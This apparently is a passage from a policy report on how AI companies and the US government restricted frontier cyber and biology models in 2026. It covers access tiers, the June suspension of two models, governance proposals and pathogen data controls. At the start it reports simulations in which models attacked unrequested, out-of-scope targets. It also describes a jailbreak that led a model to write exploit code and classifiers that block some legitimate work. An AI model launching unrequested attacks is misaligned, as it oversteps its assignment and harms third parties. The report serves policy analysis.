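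In late September, the AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release Astra that it had run in simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. In OpenAI's own earlier tests, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, Sol had by contrast gone after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never had. A model's restraint evidently depends a good deal on the test. Identity checks don't protect against unrequested attacks, since the user may be honest.

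### Anthropic's move from a chosen list to three tiers

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access through *Project Glasswing* (2026) to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

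On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic selected organisations by how much harm a breach could do, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A public version, Claude Fable 5, followed a week later. Its classifiers, programs that screen requests for signs of danger, blocked some hacking and biology questions and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told the news site Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*). Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which lacked those blocks. The US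 government suspended access to both new models later that month.

In August, Anthropic added a form of gated access that limits what users receive. Customers of its Claude Security product could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but would get back only a list of flaws and suggested patches, and could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access, because a malicious user cannot steer the model. This arrangement also suits hospitals and small firms that have no security researchers and mainly need the patch.

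Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of direct access, and Glasswing members have moved into the highest.

### OpenAI's move from identity checks to special approval

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, it set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview.

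In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model, but the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. Red adds models trained specifically for security work. The tiers differ greatly on requests for advanced techniques, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of such requests in an internal test, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% with its usual filters.

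OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stricter limits. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. OpenAI said access through Blue would follow, but it had not by 21 November. By 30 November, Blue users got fewer refusals on Astra only if they worked within an organisation already approved for Red, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher still had no ordinary route to Astra's full abilities three months after the announcement.

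The table shows OpenAI's tiers at the end of November and Anthropic's on 2 December. It draws on OpenAI's guidance for applicants and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie for individuals; registration details for organisations; the applicant's security work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real |
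| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of experience, such as certifications or an accreditation; staff background checks; company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems and a reason why the tier below is inadequate; the US government takes part in the review | Break-in tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
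| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults with an eligible paid plan; organisations | Identity and a physical security key for individuals; the organisation and its intended work | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and a separate approval | Fewer refusals on Astra; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |

Anthropic and OpenAI both continue to supervise users after approving them. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff may review requests that automated systems flag. OpenAI monitors Daybreak accounts and restricts them to approved uses. Whenever Astra uses tools, OpenAI also runs classifiers over its reasoning and actions, and these can stop a task (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

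This monitoring reduces customers' privacy. A bank that uses one of these models to examine its own systems may be sending the AI company a record of every vulnerability it has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep that record in cloud storage they control, and it already exempts some customers from data retention.

Neither company names an outside body that hears appeals. Applicants refused by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and keep any lower tier of access they already have. Anthropic may withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI tells approved users whose defensive work is still blocked to contact customer support.

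### Ten thousand flaws and an unknown number of patches

By June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed, but it described three repairs. One fixed a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another fixed a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The third closed a chain of flaws in Linux that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

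OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says its Codex Security product had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws by April. Repairs are a more meaningful measure than discoveries, but Codex Security is a code-scanning product, not one of the restricted cyber models, so the figure is little evidence of the value of restricting access. GPT-5.6-Cyber has also found more flaws than have been fixed. In August, OpenAI reported that the model had found two linked flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, one of which Google had fixed, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system, which OpenAI was still working to get repaired.

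Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching what the models find. Suppose, for illustration, that software makers can repair 500 serious flaws a month. During a six-month head start they will repair 3,000, whether the model has found 5,000 or 50,000. The extra discoveries help them choose the worst flaws to fix first, but also lengthen the list of unpatched flaws that somebody could steal.

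Users then have to install the patches. In a survey IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment did so at least once a month. A head start therefore helps most with software that updates itself, such as browsers and phone operating systems, and much less with a water plant's old equipment, whose maker may no longer issue patches.

### Access through a vendor

Just Security reported in the spring that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. This was much less serious than a theft of the model's weights, because a company can still cut off access gained through a vendor. But it showed that checking customers is not enough if vendors provide another way in.

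Wider access makes leaks more likely. If each approved organisation had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic eventually wants hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to have the best cyber tools. At that scale some leaks are close to certain, so the practical aim has to be limiting the size and duration of each one.

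Several of the October rules would help with that. Participants have to use multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December even the lowest tier must use a phishing-resistant form and give up long-lived access keys. Anthropic also caps the number of people in the two higher tiers. OpenAI requires individuals to use hardware keys, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.

The public versions need a different defence, since anyone can use them. Attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would still succeed at least once 59% of the time. This overstates the danger, because attempts aren't independent in practice and filters and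 account monitoring add protection, but it shows why OpenAI cannot rely on refusals alone.

### Who got in late

Glasswing began with companies that already had large security departments. That was defensible, because fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects many people outside the programme. But IAPS pointed out that the launch group seemed to exclude the main makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Anthropic expected the head start to be short, and two months of it had passed by the time the June expansion brought in more power and water organisations.

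Small open-source projects needed money as well as permission. They supply components to millions of products and often rely on volunteers. Anthropic let maintainers apply for access from the beginning, but its announced prices after the free credits were $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At those prices, the 100 million tokens that the AI Security Institute allowed for each attempt on its network would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. IAPS doubted that independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars to report bugs to projects that pay little or nothing for them. Anthropic's August fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security addresses this problem, but projects still need people to review and install the repairs.

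Some public agencies got access to Mythos Preview late, largely because of the government's decisions rather than Anthropic's. Donald Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, although several tested Mythos Preview anyway, according to Just Security. The administration was also reportedly resisting a plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing.

Other countries had more reason to blame the way organisations were selected for access. Just Security reported that European allies felt sidelined and asked why a private American company was making decisions so important to their security. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model in April, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly gained access in June (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)). Under the October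 rules, a European grid operator can apply for the lowest tier like any other applicant, but the US government takes part in reviewing applications for the highest. Anthropic also considers whether an applicant's government might force the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

Schools, clinics and town councils rarely run their own penetration tests, so they depend on the tools their contractors are allowed to use. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work. As of 2 December, it accepted applications for services in which the contractor's staff operate the model and for defensive products that customers cannot use to direct it. It did not accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from extending their access to clients and directs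 firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme.

### Choosing the winners in cybersecurity

In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because access to their models had become a competitive advantage for security firms. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm with access can find flaws its competitors can't, and may win their customers. The AI companies choosing among these firms also have money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

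The conflict of interest is clearest when the AI company also sells security products. Claude Security began scanning code with Mythos 5 on 21 August. Anthropic was then helping chosen partners build the model into their own tools, but in October firms outside that group could still only register interest. For several weeks, Anthropic was selling scans by its best model while deciding which other sellers could do the same. Nothing suggests that it refused anyone to protect its own product, but a firm that suspected this would have had no independent body to ask.

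In April, before Axios made its general criticism, OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and promised clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. It also says that buying its services does not guarantee access. OpenAI has kept to the April principle fairly well for Daybreak Blue but less well for its strongest models, since it chose the first Astra testers and requires special approval for GPT-6 Cyber. One factor it weighs is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which sounds more like a judgement than an objective test. The Next Web observed that OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model is, not who gets access to it.

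Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, replacing a private list with published requirements. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. These requirements still favour people who can afford certificates, but a refused firm can at least check itself against the published criteria.

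Critics want governments to take on more of this work. Just Security argues that Glasswing leaves too much to individual companies' judgement and calls for a framework that goes beyond voluntary decisions. IAPS proposes that US national laboratories run a version of Glasswing for industrial equipment, and that universities receive public grants and access to the best models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do such work.

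Public criteria would have drawbacks too. Impostors could use a detailed list to learn which documents to forge, and a public agency would probably struggle to match Anthropic's two-day target for the lowest tier. Government selection could also become a tool of foreign policy, which is a concern for applicants outside the United States. A more modest reform would leave the first decision with the company but require it to give reasons, publish how many applicants it refuses in each tier, and let an independent panel hear appeals. The panel would need to see only the disputed cases, and it could start with appeals from security firms that compete with the company that refused them.

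## The US government's suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department withdrew the last restrictions on 30 June. No published rule set out when the government could recall a model or how a company could restore access to it, so the government and Anthropic worked out the process during the suspension.

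### What the order covered

The order restricted exports and foreign access but did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* correctly says. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required a licence for any export or transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Americans in the United States could therefore lawfully have kept using Fable 5. Hersman (2026) describes a broader order in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writing that the government forced Anthropic to take the models down.

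An early report, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026), relayed an Axios story that Anthropic would also need a licence for "domestic transfer". This wording was confusing because the letter's phrase was "transfer (in-country)", which in export law means a change of user or use within a foreign country.

Anthropic had little practical choice but to shut the models down for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and could not have verified hundreds of millions of users that evening. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's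 Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

### An export that never left the country

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation lets the department notify a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An expert cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never before used its power to impose interim controls.

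*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, explains why the legal basis is doubtful. Customers sent requests to the models and received answers, but the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or its source code, was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. The military-intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a hospital in Britain and an intelligence officer in Beijing.

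Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fear. But if remote access to a model counts as an export, the same reasoning could cover almost any American AI service with foreign customers or employees.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The letter cited the risk from foreign military intelligence but did not explain what had changed since the release. The immediate cause was a tip from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Reddie.

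Anthropic and the government described the problem differently. On 12 June, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It understood that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That criticism concerns the company's conduct and doesn't indicate how dangerous the jailbreak was.

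Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledging that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight produced the same demonstration, which suggests that a Chinese intelligence officer would not have needed Fable to get it.

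This is better evidence than anything the government published, but it is not conclusive. Weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers obtained, yet the same technique might have produced something worse on a harder target. An official who feared that the technique might unlock the full abilities of Mythos had reason to want more tests, and arguably to want the model offline during them. But government evaluators had already tested Fable's safeguards before release, and iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

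Anthropic mainly objected that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything new. That is hard to dispute, since even OpenAI's later Astra failed some of OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

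### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" named in an annex to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fortune (2026) reported that his letter did not mention Fable 5. Officials can vet a short list of defenders but not the general public, which helps explain the order.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks ordinary coding and debugging requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards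 and those in place when the government restricted the model, and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026), but he did not define the term. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government to decide which other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could have Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but after losing its two best models for more than two weeks, it probably did not see this consultation as optional.

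### The cost of having no procedure

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order within two days. Defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, while attackers could keep using every other model on the market. Two weeks is about 8% of the defenders' head start if rivals needed only six months to catch up.

Neither foreign customers nor American firms with foreign staff had any warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools and automated agents that sent requests to the restricted models, because foreign employees might be using the models through them without knowing it. A business outside the United States could reasonably conclude that it might lose access to an American model on a Friday evening without explanation.

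The letter described how to apply for a licence, but neither it nor any published rule let Anthropic contest the finding of danger before an independent body. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 act and other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The act exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so challenging the government's evidence is much harder than challenging its legal authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

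Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The June proposal did not include a formula for combining the scores, and the choice of formula affects which techniques rank as most serious. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3. A well-known trick that adds nothing to existing tools might score 0, 1, 3 and 3, for a total of 7. A secret technique that gives experts a large advantage might score 3, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 6. Adding the scores ranks the harmless trick higher, and multiplying them gives zero for both. Under a sensible rule, evaluators would first check whether the technique adds any dangerous capability, and use the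 other scores only if it does. By that rule, the results in Amazon's report would not have justified a recall.

### The framework that the White House kept secret

On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, Donald Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Officials would also help developers choose the trusted partners, but the order gave no criteria for the choice, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out.

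The president's order also ruled out mandatory licensing under the new framework. Soon afterwards, Lutnick used export law to impose a licensing requirement on one company when he told Anthropic to apply for a licence.

Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether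 participating companies could still share models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have released the framework since.

The government has a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because developers could train their models to do badly on a published test, and the test might reveal which weaknesses worry American agencies most. But an attacker would learn nothing useful from the names of the deciding officials, the deadlines or the way to appeal. Anthropic lacked this information in June, and the White House could publish it without releasing the test.

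### A fusion centre for threat information

Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, compares the June negotiations to a "pickup game" in which the players invented the rules as they went. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a standing body where government and company staff with security clearances would exchange classified information. Agencies would tell developers which hostile groups were seeking which capabilities, and developers would report suspicious use of their models. She argues that existing bodies can share unclassified warnings but lack the legal authority, secure computers and cleared staff to exchange classified information.

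In June, such a centre could have compared Amazon's report with intelligence about real attackers in a day or two, and both sides would have seen the same evidence. The centre would be even more useful for biological threats, where there are few past attacks to learn from. But it would not limit how the Commerce Department could use the information. It would also work largely in secret, and many of the foreign nationals who build these models could not get security clearances. Hersman wants strong protections for civil liberties, which would need to include some outside check on the centre's advice.

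### Licences, private certifiers and auditors

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would rely more on private verification. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government authorise and supervise private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices. Participation would be voluntary. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misused their models, but would lose it if they behaved recklessly.

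Ball prefers this to licensing because he doubts that a government agency could keep up with the technology, and because he fears political control over a tool that people use to think and write. Supporters of licensing can reply that a public licence would come with criteria, reasons and a right of appeal, and that Anthropic bore the burden of a licence in June without any of these. Both arguments have force, but a licence to release Fable would not have been enough, since the government had reportedly approved the launch and changed its mind within three days. Any licensing law would also have to limit the grounds for revoking a licence.

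Private certifiers have weaknesses too. They might compete for customers by being lenient, and they would not know what the intelligence agencies know. A certificate also would not have stopped Lutnick unless the law had required him to rebut it.

The administration itself opted for outside audits in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results and enforce repairs. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". This approach appeals to an administration whose vice president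 said he would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have the board committee meet (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

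An auditor already familiar with Fable's safeguards could have given officials a quick second opinion in June. The value of that opinion would depend on the auditor's independence, since the company would pay the auditor. The accord also places duties only on companies, so it would not have required the government to consult the auditor or explain why it disagreed.

### Security agencies and political control

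In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI whatever critics think. Companies can offer only assurances that, for instance, the weights will probably not be stolen or few jailbreaks will get through, and he doubts that intelligence officials will accept these. Agencies also know things that developers do not, such as which foreign units are trying to obtain a model. A company is also a poor judge in its own case. When Anthropic said publicly that the Fable jailbreak was minor, it had confidentially filed for an IPO, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion.

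The case against security agencies rests partly on the same administration's earlier treatment of Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, ordering federal agencies to stop using its products and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it. The government later had to give its reasons in court, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found the measures illegal and baseless, though a narrower case over a different Pentagon rule was still pending in late August (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)).

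None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Lutnick lifted the order in 18 days, which would make it mild as retaliation. But Gold reported that people involved in early discussions of the executive order had already suggested banning foreign nationals from working on such models, so at least part of the remedy predated the jailbreak. On the day Trump signed the executive order, an analyst at the Cato Institute warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Because the government did not publish its evidence in June, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted from caution or hostility.

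Leicht proposes dividing the power among intelligence and civilian agencies, Congress and outside bodies. Emergency orders are a good place to start. Congress could let the Commerce Department suspend a model at once but make the order lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge with access to the classified evidence extended it. Officials could still act on a Friday evening, but they would have two weeks to prove their case. The FRONTIER Act already provides for emergency orders, so it could include this limit, though any bill would probably need Trump's signature. Congress can issue subpoenas without his signature, and Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majorities are eager to do so. The unpublished framework would be an obvious document to request.

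## Restricting biological design tools, pathogen data and DNA orders

Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked some biology questions as well as hacking ones. Besides chatbots, scientists also use biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological sequences. A chatbot can explain a paper to a student or suggest why an experiment failed, while a design tool might take a protein's structure and return candidate sequences that mean little to anyone without training. Roughly speaking, people worry that chatbots will give beginners skills they lack and that design tools will help experts make something worse than nature has produced.

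Companies run the leading chatbots on their own servers, where they can check who is using them. University groups build many of the biological design tools and publish them in full, so often nobody can check the users. Governments and developers can restrict the data used to train a tool, the finished tool, the accounts of people who use a general model, or orders for physical DNA. Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA order, because malicious code can run as soon as someone writes it, whereas a genetic design is harmless until someone makes it. Biological threats can also take longer to counter, since a software maker can sometimes patch a flaw within days but a new vaccine takes months at best.

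### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on what chatbots do for beginners comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks chosen to model the skills needed to produce a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions. In those sessions, 77 participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

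Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial had too few successes to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the rate with AI could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%.

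Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because far fewer people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group seemed to make somewhat more partial progress, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis, devised after they saw how few people had finished, suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a hand movement or a healthy sample looks like.

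The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It does not settle whether 2026 models could. Participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. Newer models and more practised users might do better. But the trial gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, which a real beginner would have to find or build.

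No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so developers rely largely on their own tests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but did not judge that it crossed the company's threshold for helping experts create new ones. Anthropic therefore applied stronger safeguards. This precaution is reasonable when there is so little evidence, but it burdens legitimate users whether or not the danger is real.

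### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

A developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by withholding the data it would learn from. The Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, did this with Evo 2, a model that analyses and designs DNA. Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters. By the formula used for language models, training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 22 times the threshold for biological models in the revoked US order.

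Arc Institute excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from its model's training data, according to its *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025). It then released the weights, code and training data to everyone. Because Arc could not recall the weights after release, it had to make its main safety choice before training.

The journal commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the omission made Evo 2 measurably worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at related prediction tasks. This is encouraging for biosecurity, but it also makes the model less useful to scientists trying to predict how a human virus will change. Exclusion has proved only partly durable, because researchers who had the missing kind of data have restored some of the lost ability.

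### Five levels for pathogen data

If a model's abilities depend on its data, a government could restrict the most sensitive data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. A version of the scheme appeared in *Science* in February 2026. They note that more than 100 researchers had endorsed some form of data control at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on early rules for genetic engineering.

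The vast majority of biological data would fall into BDL-0 and stay open to everyone. BDL-1 covers data that would teach a model what the viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms generally look like. BDL-2 covers data on properties that matter for animal outbreaks, including the ability to jump between species. BDL-3 covers data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist treatment, and BDL-4 covers data on changes that would make a potential pandemic virus worse than known strains.

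Controls would get stricter with each level. Data providers could keep signed logs of who had used a dataset, require hardware keys and limit how much anyone downloads. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour trusted research environments, in which scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that pass a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Scientists could also train a model there, but could not take out the weights if the training data were highly hazardous. Large training runs would need special computing clusters, which few universities have.

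The scheme depends on the most dangerous abilities requiring experimental data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be true but acknowledge that it may not be. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and enormous numbers of sequences are public. If that approach keeps improving, restrictions on experimental data will achieve less. The controls would also apply only to new data, so they would offer little protection at first and more as new experiments overtook old ones.

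Outbreaks are the hardest case for restrictions on pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing saves lives, but someone would still have to decide that an outbreak is significant. Scientists posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus online on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine sequence three days later. The World Health Organization did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. A bare genome would fall under the lightest restrictions, but making the exemption depend on such a declaration could still delay the more detailed data that follow. An automatic exemption for any newly detected human disease would be faster, but officials could not recall the data once the outbreak ended.

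### NTI's four risk levels for tools

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological threats, proposed a system for controlling access to the tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels and sets different conditions for downloading a model and for using it through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the model on the developer's computers.

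| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
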